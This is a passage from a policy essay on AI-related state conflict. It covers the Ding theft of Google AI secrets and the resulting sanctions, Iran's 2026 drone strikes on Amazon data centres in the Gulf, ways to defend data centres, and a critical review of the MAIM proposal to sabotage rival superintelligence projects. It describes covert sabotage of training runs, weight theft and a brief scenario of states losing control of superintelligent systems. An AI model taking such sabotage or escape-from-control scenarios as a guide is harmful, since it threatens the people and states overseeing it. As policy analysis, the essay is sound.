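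That range is low because American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on how much money the victim lost. Google still had its files and doesn't appear to have lost any sales because of the theft. A developer whose weights were copied might face the same problem, although it could at least show what the model cost to train.

The judge described Ding's conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the remaining ones.

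The case shows how hard it can be to prove in court what a state suspects. The thief was in custody, the files were in his own account and his sales pitch was in writing, yet prosecutors couldn't persuade the judge that he had knowingly served the Chinese state. They would have much less evidence against a hacker in Beijing.

### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme that grew out of the Chinese branch of the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator. The sanctions were the second use of the 2022 Act and the first against Chinese entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

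The Act covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, the day it became law. Ding had already been copying files for more than seven months, so the State Department relied on the theft after that date.

Zhisuan was a small start-up whose founder was already facing prison, so the more important sanctions target was its alleged investor, MiraclePlus. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. If the State Department is right, other investors now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, but if MiraclePlus is right, they may conclude that checking wouldn't have protected them.

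Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures," in a statement quoted by ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A week later, China's Commerce Ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten the country's interests. The proposed penalties include bans on trade, new investment and entry to China, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The ministry could impose them before any harm occurred, and could lift them if the offender stopped or paid compensation. The American Act does not set out a similar way for companies to have sanctions lifted.

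The draft matters for any red line on AI theft because China now has models and methods worth stealing. If the United States treats theft of secrets as a threat to national security, American companies can expect Beijing to do the same.

### Late penalties, mostly on people and companies

| Case | Alleged theft began | First American penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army hackers, Unit 61398 | 2006 | Charges, May 2014 | No trial |
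| Micron's memory designs | 2015 | Entity List, October 2018 | $60 million fine for UMC; Jinhua acquitted |
| Hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security | 2006 | Charges, December 2018 | No trial |
| Aircraft-engine technology | 2013 | Xu's arrest, April 2018 | 20 years in prison |
| Google's AI infrastructure | May 2022 | Ding's arrest, March 2024 | A year in prison; sanctions on five entities |

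In every case the government responded years after the alleged theft began, partly because the theft took time to discover and partly because prosecutors needed time to prepare charges they could defend. The penalties applied to individuals and companies, except for the tariffs, which applied to China as a whole and had the loosest connection to theft. No administration used force in response to any of these thefts, and international law would not have permitted it.

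Political consequences also discouraged the United States from imposing harsher penalties. In 2015 it shelved sanctions after securing a promise from China, and in June 2026 it withheld a large batch of Entity List additions to avoid upsetting Beijing. American companies trade with China, so nearly every serious penalty hurts some of them.

### What this predicts for stolen weights

If a Chinese agency stole an American model's weights, this record suggests that the developer and the FBI would spend months investigating, possibly in secret. Prosecutors might eventually charge several hackers in China. If investigators could identify a company that ran the copy, the State Department could use the 2022 Act against it, and the Commerce Department could add it to the Entity List unless it was already there.

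Such a response would come too late to deprive the thief of much. The sanctions over Google's secrets came four years and five months after Ding's first upload. If training efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, a developer could match a stolen model after that long with about 1 percent of the computation originally used to train it. A government that expected a large advantage from the weights could easily decide that the advantage outweighed such a late penalty.

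The United States could tolerate past delays because the harm was slow and fell mainly on companies. Westinghouse and Micron might lose sales over a decade, which left time to build a case. A stolen model that could do most of the work of AI researchers would be different if officials believed it might let a rival catch up with the leading American models within months, or give its military an immediate advantage. They would then want to stop the thief from using the copy, which indictments can't do. They might try to delete it, cut off the chips running it or damage the data centre that held it.

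The atomic theft is a reason to doubt that they would go so far, although investigators identified Fuchs too late for force to undo the damage. The government is most likely to break with its usual pattern if the developer discovers the theft within days, has good evidence of where the file went, and convinces officials that the thief hasn't yet had time to benefit. Better detection would make an ordinary theft easier to punish, and would also make it more tempting to use sabotage or force against a theft that looked decisive.

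## What happened when Iran struck data centres in the Gulf?

The first open attacks on major data centres came during a war that was not fought over data centres. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March its drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud-computing company.

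Banks and other businesses rented storage and computing power in these data centres, which don't seem to have been used to train frontier models. Still, the strikes are the best evidence so far of how a data centre holds up under attack and how governments react.

### From "at least a day" to never

AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres that customers can use as backups for each other. In its first notice, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, AWS said that "objects" had hit a UAE data centre at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), causing sparks and a fire. That fits the outage log published by Snowflake, a large customer, as *AWS* (2026), which starts five minutes earlier. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because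 someone mistook Pacific time for local time.

Drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting did further damage. Two of Amazon's three UAE zones were badly impaired, and banking apps, payment systems and ride-hailing services failed across the region. Amazon at first described a "localized power issue". It confirmed drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, as The Stack noted. The first alert from Bahrain came more than 17 hours after the first UAE strike, according to the copies of Amazon's notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

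Amazon's repair estimates kept getting longer. On 2 March it expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. By 30 April it expected repairs in Bahrain and the UAE to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On 15 September it said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to anything customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company had exhausted every option to recover the data left in Bahrain and would give its next update on that region in early 2027. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each.

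The Bahrain region might have kept running after the first strike, but it then lost a second zone. Amazon dates that disruption to April, but Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a customer's log, records trouble in a second zone by 24 March, so there may have been more than one incident. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the country's most powerful military force, claimed a later attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, and that a Bahraini ministry reported a fire.

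Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Spreading data across zones works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once. If each of three zones has an independent chance *p* of a long outage in a given year, the chance of losing at least two is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1 percent, the probability is about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that outages are independent, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day. Most customers recovered by restoring backups or moving to other regions.

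### Did Iran mean to hit them?

The Guards claimed responsibility. According to *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026), they told state media that they wanted to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports more simply that the Guards attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

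RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE sites. Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and its drones could easily hit something as large as a data centre. The evidence that Iran aimed at the Bahrain site is much weaker. Amazon described a nearby drone strike, while RUSI and Desmarais describe falling debris. Just Security could not tell whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

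RUSI also doubts that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. It suggests Iran wanted to penalise support for the American military, frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. These motives would explain the choice of target even if the strikes had no military effect.

### The threats that followed

On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guards, listed about 30 sites in Israel, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE that belonged to American technology companies. It chose most of them for their role in developing AI or coordinating cloud services.

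The Guards issued a more specific threat on 31 March, according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). They named technology companies that they accused of helping to find and kill Iranian leaders, and promised to destroy one company facility for every further assassination in Iran. They also told the companies' staff in the region to leave their workplaces, and anyone within a kilometre to leave the area. Most reports give the number as 18, but The Next Web names 19 companies, including Amazon and the Emirati AI company G42.

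Two days later, Iranian media reported a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Dubai authorities denied it, according to Kommersant's *Новый метод войны*.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt AI computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and the American company Oracle are due to operate. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

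On 18 October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, wrote on X that a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming. He told governments, funds and companies in the region to provide "no finance, equity, land and energy" to AI or data companies that aid invasions or the killing of children, or else "face our enforcement", according to the English text in AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*. State broadcaster Press TV's *Iran to set up authority to control regional data flow, Qalibaf says* (2026) describes a body that would check and control the flow of data in the region, which is a different role from punishing investors. Gooya News' *قالیباف به کشورهای خلیج فارس* (2026) notes that Ghalibaf named no companies and didn't explain the authority's structure, powers or start date.

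These threats show how hard it is to draw a usable red line. The 31 March threat tied a fairly clear penalty to a recognisable act, but the threatened companies couldn't stop Israel from killing Iranian officials. At most, they could have lobbied Washington or withdrawn from military contracts. Ghalibaf's threat was better directed, because Gulf governments decide who gets their land, money and electricity. But those governments couldn't tell which companies to avoid, and Iran had attacked the Gulf states before making any such demand, so they had little reason to believe that compliance would keep them safe.

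### Were Amazon's buildings lawful targets?

The legal question is what these particular buildings did for the American or Israeli military.

Iran's supporters can point to Amazon's military work. Amazon shares an American military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies, and RUSI says AWS hosts Maven, a system the American military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. Amazon and Google also jointly won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساخت‌های هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, published in Iran in November, argues that a site serving both the economy and the military loses its civilian protection. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances.

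But these contracts were with the company, and don't show that the buildings Iran hit did any military work. Mehr claims that Amazon's Bahrain site handled work under the Pentagon contract, but gives no source. Even if the claim is true, Iran may not have been aiming at the Bahrain site on 2 March, and the claim doesn't help to justify the two direct hits in the UAE.

The Guards' explanation also weakens their legal case. The law presumes that such a building is civilian when there is doubt, and a force that says it struck a data centre to find out what it does for the enemy has more or less admitted that it didn't know. Iran may have had secret intelligence that it couldn't reveal, but then it would have had less need to carry out a strike to find out.

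Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. RUSI is more cautious about the rule, because armed forces can't reliably tell who is using a large commercial data centre, and cloud companies don't publish their customers or where they keep each customer's data. Computing work can also move between regions, which makes a military user harder to identify and reduces the military advantage of an attack.

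The law also protects data-centre staff. UNIDIR notes that they are civilians, although they could lose their protection while directly participating in hostilities. Replacing a faulty server would probably not count as direct participation, even if the data centre has a military customer. The Guards' evacuation warning was a sensible precaution if they meant to attack, but a warning doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target.

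### The strike on Tehran

Iran's enemies also damaged a data centre in Tehran in a strike on 11 March, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS. The centre was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data for the Guards and the Iranian army. The strike interrupted military pay and took the bank's online services down at least temporarily. Opinio Juris, which attributes the strikes on Tehran to the United States and Israel, says too little is known to judge whether they were lawful.

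The case for the strike is stronger than Iran's in one respect, because the attacker apparently knew what the building held. But paying soldiers supports fighting only indirectly, and the bank's other customers presumably lost access to their money too. The strike would be easier to defend under the broader American definition of military targets.

The Bank Sepah strike in Tehran also made it harder for Washington to claim that data centres deserve special protection, because any rule broad enough to condemn the attack on Amazon's buildings could also have applied to that strike.

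### Part of a wider war

The United States does not appear to have announced any penalty specifically for the attacks on Amazon's data centres, and the Gulf states and the UN Security Council do not seem to have treated data centres as a separate category of offence. They had no legal need to, because firing a drone into another country without justification breaks the same rule whether it hits a server or a warehouse. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone.

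It is also hard to see what significant further penalty the United States could have threatened, since by the end of March it had already struck more than 10,000 targets in Iran.

Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS commentary, wants Washington to declare that it will view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She would leave the list of companies vague and meet the first violation with "decisive force". The main benefit of such a pledge is that enemies would know in advance that hitting a company in a third country would not keep the United States out. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the pledge would have added little here. It would matter more in peacetime, but then the vague list could draw Washington into a fight over a building few Americans had heard of.

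The Gulf governments mostly treated the strikes as a resilience problem. In November, the UAE's head of cyber security called data centres "critical national infrastructure" and said that protection must extend to substations, cable routes, undersea links and outside suppliers with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). In July, the American government announced rules giving G42, and American companies operating in the UAE, access to advanced AI chips without export licences, according to the regional business outlet EnterpriseAM.

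Since the strikes on Amazon, attackers have also hit data centres in Russia and Ukraine, according to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*. Iran faced no specific penalty, which may have encouraged these attackers, but Russia and Ukraine had already been bombing each other's infrastructure for years.

### Did the attacks scare investors away?

If Iran wanted to drive AI companies out of the Gulf, it has had limited success so far. EnterpriseAM reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI construction, despite delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon plans to offer up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

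New commitments are a better test of the war's effect on investment than continued construction, because a company has good reason to finish a half-built data centre. Tahir Gok, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says several developers have told him their boards are more cautious about further investment. OpenAI, which planned to take a fifth of the capacity of the UAE's largest AI campus, still hadn't signed a lease by mid-September, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on the infrastructure. Gok also warns against attributing all of the caution to the war, since investors are waiting to see whether Gulf data centres can attract enough customers.

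### Ways to protect a data centre abroad

The Amazon sites were small compared with the data centres now being built in the Gulf, where a similar fire would cost far more. By one estimate, AI chips and the infrastructure around them cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so a single 200-megawatt facility could hold $10 billion of equipment.

| Measure | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
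| Nets and jamming | Catch small drones or send them off course | Little use against ballistic missiles |
| Interceptors | Shoot down drones and missiles | Expensive, and a large attack can use up the stock |
| Dispersal | Limits what one strike can destroy | More sites to guard |
| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, spare parts | Reduce damage and speed up repairs | May not survive a direct hit |
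| Underground sites | Protect the chips from most drones | Slow and costly to build |
| Backup abroad | Saves data and weights | Doesn't save the chips |
| Insurance | Pays for some of the loss | Doesn't provide replacement computing |

Air defence would struggle to protect a building that must never be hit. If interceptors stop each drone with probability *q*, the chance of stopping all *n* drones is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 95 percent, the building has a 77 percent chance of escaping an attack by five drones and a 36 percent chance of escaping one by 20. At the same rate, about 140 of the missiles and drones fired at the UAE would have got through. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are soft targets that anyone can find on Google Maps.

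Backing up data abroad is far cheaper, but many countries require some data to stay within their borders. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that a company may therefore have to choose between losing data in a war and paying a large fine. After the strikes, the UAE, which is usually strict about this, let some organisations move data out of the country. A small country could also agree in advance to store its data in a friendly one, as Estonia has done with its "data embassy".

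Each spare copy of a frontier model's weights also gives thieves another chance to steal them. A developer worried about both missiles and spies would probably want very few backups, all encrypted and stored far from the war.

Private insurers may refuse to pay for acts of war. Harding suggests that the American government could act as a backup insurer in that case. This would help companies keep operating, but taxpayers would cover some of the risk of building close to Iran.

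### The UAE changes its plan

Before the war, the UAE planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centres on one 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. The project is led by G42, a company controlled by a brother of the UAE's president. Six people familiar with the plan told Reuters in September that the government was revising it. Most of the campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, with interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting some sites underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

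Suppose the UAE split the 5-gigawatt campus into 25 sites of 200 megawatts each. Destroying one would remove only 4 percent of the capacity, but defenders would have to protect 25 places, and guarding each as heavily as the original campus would be prohibitively expensive. Many small sites can run a model for users, but the distance between them would slow a single large training run or force engineers to redesign it.

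Moving military data into the mountains could make commercial data centres safer, legally as well as practically. An enemy would have a weaker argument for bombing them if the armed forces visibly kept their computing elsewhere. But the enemy would have to believe the two were separate, and the UAE would have to resist using spare commercial capacity for military work in an emergency.

The revision will do least to protect the most exposed part of the project, Stargate UAE. This $30 billion first phase is staying where it is, although the builders are expected to add some protection from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating before the end of 2026, and Iran has already shown the site on a map. The air defences at the nearby Al Dhafra base may cover the cluster, but Iran has repeatedly attacked the base.

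The plan wasn't final as of October, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the changes would cost or delay construction. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

### Who should respond when American chips are hit abroad?

The host state has the clearest duty to protect a data centre on its territory, and the clearest legal claim after an attack. But the owner of the chips and the developer whose model runs on them may be in other countries.

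The public terms of the American AI agreements with Gulf states mostly cover who may have the chips. In return for access to them, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, invest in American data centres and prevent the diversion of American technology. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025 that offers access to American systems in exchange for protecting the technology. Neither country's published terms appear to commit the United States to defending data centres in the Gulf.

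The separate defence agreements don't clearly fill the gap. The United States named the UAE a "major defence partner" in 2024, which means closer military cooperation but no promise to fight. It signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia on the same visit as the AI partnership. The White House's summary of that agreement mentioned deterrence and easier business for American arms companies, but no promise to treat an attack on the kingdom as an attack on the United States. A 2023 agreement with Bahrain requires the parties to meet immediately at the highest level after an attack and work out a response.

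The United States has used its strongest language about Qatar. In an executive order of October 2025, it said it would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. A large data centre could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. But a later president could revoke the order, and Tasnim included sites in Qatar on its list of targets despite the order.

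A guarantee based on American ownership would cover Amazon's buildings in the UAE, but might not cover Stargate UAE, which an Emirati company is building. One based on American-made chips would cover a large share of the world's data centres. Washington could limit the guarantee to sites where American developers train or store frontier models. That would match the national interest more closely, but Washington would have to tell potential attackers which sites those were.

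A US guarantee to defend AI data centres in the Middle East would also give companies less reason to build somewhere safer. Winter-Levy has argued since before the war that building them there makes the United States too dependent on other countries. Washington could make its help conditional on companies keeping backups elsewhere and on host governments paying for air defence. An attacker would then have less to gain, even if it doubted that the United States would fight over a data centre.

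## Would states sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it pulling ahead?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets out a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state would sabotage a rival's AI project in peacetime because the project itself threatened to leave everyone else powerless. Iran, by contrast, attacked Amazon's data centres during a war that was already under way, and gave Amazon's support for the American military as its reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict on the way to superintelligence, though he thinks it is the wrong one.

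### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a rival's AI project if it gets close to building superintelligence, rather than wait to see whether the rival can control the system. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival. A rival that kept control might be able to develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that would stop other countries' nuclear forces from deterring it. If the rival lost control, the system might endanger everyone.

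A promise of good behaviour wouldn't change this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes.

Delaney notes that the threat comes from the gap between countries rather than from any particular level of capability. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. That gap could matter much more if one country fully automated its AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". If recursion made research ten times as fast, a country that started it six months early would make five years of progress at the old pace before its rival could begin.

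The last premise is that sabotage is feasible. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most developers' security is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default. Even without a treaty, any state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, provided governments recognise the situation they are in.

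Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under their article separates the two fairly well. The forecast is that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects and will have reason to, and the recommendation is that states should keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

### The escalation ladder

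| Rung, from the bottom | What the attacker does | Covert or overt? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' communications, devices and facilities | Covert |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades training runs, makes chips fail or steals weights | Covert |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables data centres or the power plants that supply them | Overt |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | Overt |
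| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | Overt |

An attacker crosses an important threshold when it moves from covert sabotage to an overt cyberattack. The victim of covert sabotage may not know it was attacked, and if it does know, it can keep quiet to avoid a public confrontation. After an overt attack, the victim's government has to explain to its own public how it will respond. Physical attacks cross another threshold, because they can kill people and are much more likely to give the victim a legal right to use force.

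The ladder gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. In MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis considers this useful because nobody knows in advance how well each kind of sabotage works.

But covert actions are a poor way to warn a rival, as in the invented case of Arden and Belmark. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks fail, early attacks can serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line, but this works only if the rival recognises them as attacks.

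Weight theft fits this ladder better than one based on damage. The same reader says that stealing a rival's weights arguably maims its project, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. A government that accepted this reasoning might see theft as the mildest way to prevent a monopoly, while the victim might see it as grounds for sanctions.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to look after itself. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. They recommend similar restraint about fortifying data centres, along with several other measures:

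- Governments should tell one another what their escalation ladders look like, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- They should improve their ability to disable AI projects by hacking, which would make missiles less necessary.
- Developers should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians.
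- States should use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.
- They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which the threat might not deter.

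Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could go further by banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or by dismantling some of their computing capacity, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A country with less capacity would take longer to build a dangerous system in secret.

Remote sites would protect civilians in an attack, but they would also make it easier for a government to order one. Few owners want their buildings to be easy targets. The UAE had good reasons to plan stronger protection for its AI data centres after the strikes in the Gulf, but a government that believed in MAIM would worry about those plans if the data centres were meant for training frontier models.

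### Can a rival see the danger in time?

To stop a dangerous project, a state has to know that the project exists and how far along it is. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States or China could reliably know this about the other.

Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data, which are much harder to observe. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less than leading American models and surprised senior American policymakers. Progress might also come too quickly for an intelligence service to follow, or happen in many laboratories at once. Trying to monitor a rival's progress could make matters worse, because a spy who can see how a project is going can often steal from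 it too.

A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Harmless projects will greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. If there were 200 large AI projects, ten of them dangerous, an intelligence service that judged nine out of ten projects of each kind correctly would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false.

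Barnett and Scher express the problem of speed as a race against a rival's "breakout time", the time it needs to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Put as a formula, the threat works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < breakout time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They add that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it.

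This reply only partly answers the objection. Rivals would misread each other in an ordinary race too, but under MAIM they would act on what they think they see, so a mistake that might otherwise have led to more spending on AI could lead to an attack. The estimate of months or years is also a forecast about something that has never happened.

MIRI's essay also points out that the plan for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack if a rival crosses the line, but it needs those inspections to see whether the rival has crossed it. The essay concludes that the state might have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. The reader who defends MAIM suggests what may be a milder option, which is to threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Satellites have a good chance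 of spotting construction on that scale, so a state could enforce this line without inspections.

### Where does a dangerous project begin?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards superintelligence so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack.

The MIRI essay adds that AI abilities develop together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so its developer could approach the line while working on a commercial product. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and a foreign government would know even less. Later training or better software around the model can also add to its abilities after it has passed a safety test.

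Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They argue that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. This answers the criticism that MAIM has no red line. It is also better to prohibit an activity than a vague level of intelligence, because a government can stop an activity.

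A red line on automating AI research could still be approached in small steps. Automation may rise from a fifth of the research to a half and then to nearly all of it, with people still approving the results. If Anthropic is right that this could happen as soon as early 2027, governments may not have long to decide how much human involvement is enough. The MIRI essay argues for drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would mean giving up or delaying many of the benefits of AI.

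Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precisely defined red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

This is a good example of useful vagueness, but it fits AI research imperfectly. Everybody would notice if the grid went down, whereas experts might argue for months about whether a laboratory had fully automated its research. The example is also awkward for MAIM because it suggests that the target can deter an attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, as stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept China and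 Russia from attacking the grid, it could also keep them from attacking a large data centre's power supply.

### Does sabotage have to stop the project?

Sabotage mostly causes delay, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that it may get harder as training comes to depend less on large central sites. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence could slow progress at the frontier for a while but probably couldn't halt it permanently. They expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI, even if today's big clusters were destroyed.

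MIRI's essay reports that teams playing the United States and China in two planning games often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and that both countries kept making progress, but more slowly. According to the essay, neither hacking nor even missile strikes had halted AI development in any game observed so far. The sample is limited, as the essay acknowledges, and games reflect their designers' assumptions.

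Mazarr makes the stronger claim that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a whole AI industry, but it matters less if the dangerous project occupies a few sites, as the largest training runs do now.

The size of the prize makes incomplete sabotage a weak deterrent. Let *V* be the value that a government places on winning, *C* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage makes it fail. If the government cares only about average results and fears no further punishment, it will go ahead when

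(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

If winning is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to discourage the attempt. As the MIRI essay acknowledges, real leaders are often more cautious than this, and may not risk a huge investment if there is even a moderate chance of losing it. But leaders who believe the loser will be conquered or destroyed might accept very poor odds of success.

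Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a believable threat might fail, because a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They say the threat would encourage a rival to choose less dangerous methods than full automation, and make it spend some of its research money on protection. If the rival ignored repeated warnings and fortified its sites, they add, other states would at least know what it intended.

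That defence is reasonable, but it supports a more modest proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM to the nuclear standoff, in which no power dares to try for a monopoly. In the 2025 reply, the goal is to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

Rehman and colleagues' argument is also weaker if the red line is narrow. A government that refrained from automating its research could keep its data centres, its current models and most of its AI industry. If it went ahead and rivals bombed the data centres, it could lose all of them. Sabotage can also prevent a monopoly just by delaying the leader. If the follower is six months behind, a six-month delay to the leader's project would bring them level. But the follower would need to repeat the attack whenever the leader pulled ahead again, and might find it harder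 each time.

### Is the threat aggression or self-defence?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is defending a balance of power. They also argue that pursuing such dominance can be considered an act of war, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes.

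Norms may well change, but for now the law mostly supports the critics, since training a model within a country's own borders isn't an armed attack. Wildeford and Delaney see the same obstacle in politics, because people currently regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. For MAIM to work, people would have to see building a large enough AI system as the greater provocation. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons for adopting that view, but they don't show that any government has adopted it.

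Critics also say that MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable. The table lists Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions with the replies from MAIM's defenders.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Does AI meet it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | Full automation of AI research can serve as one |
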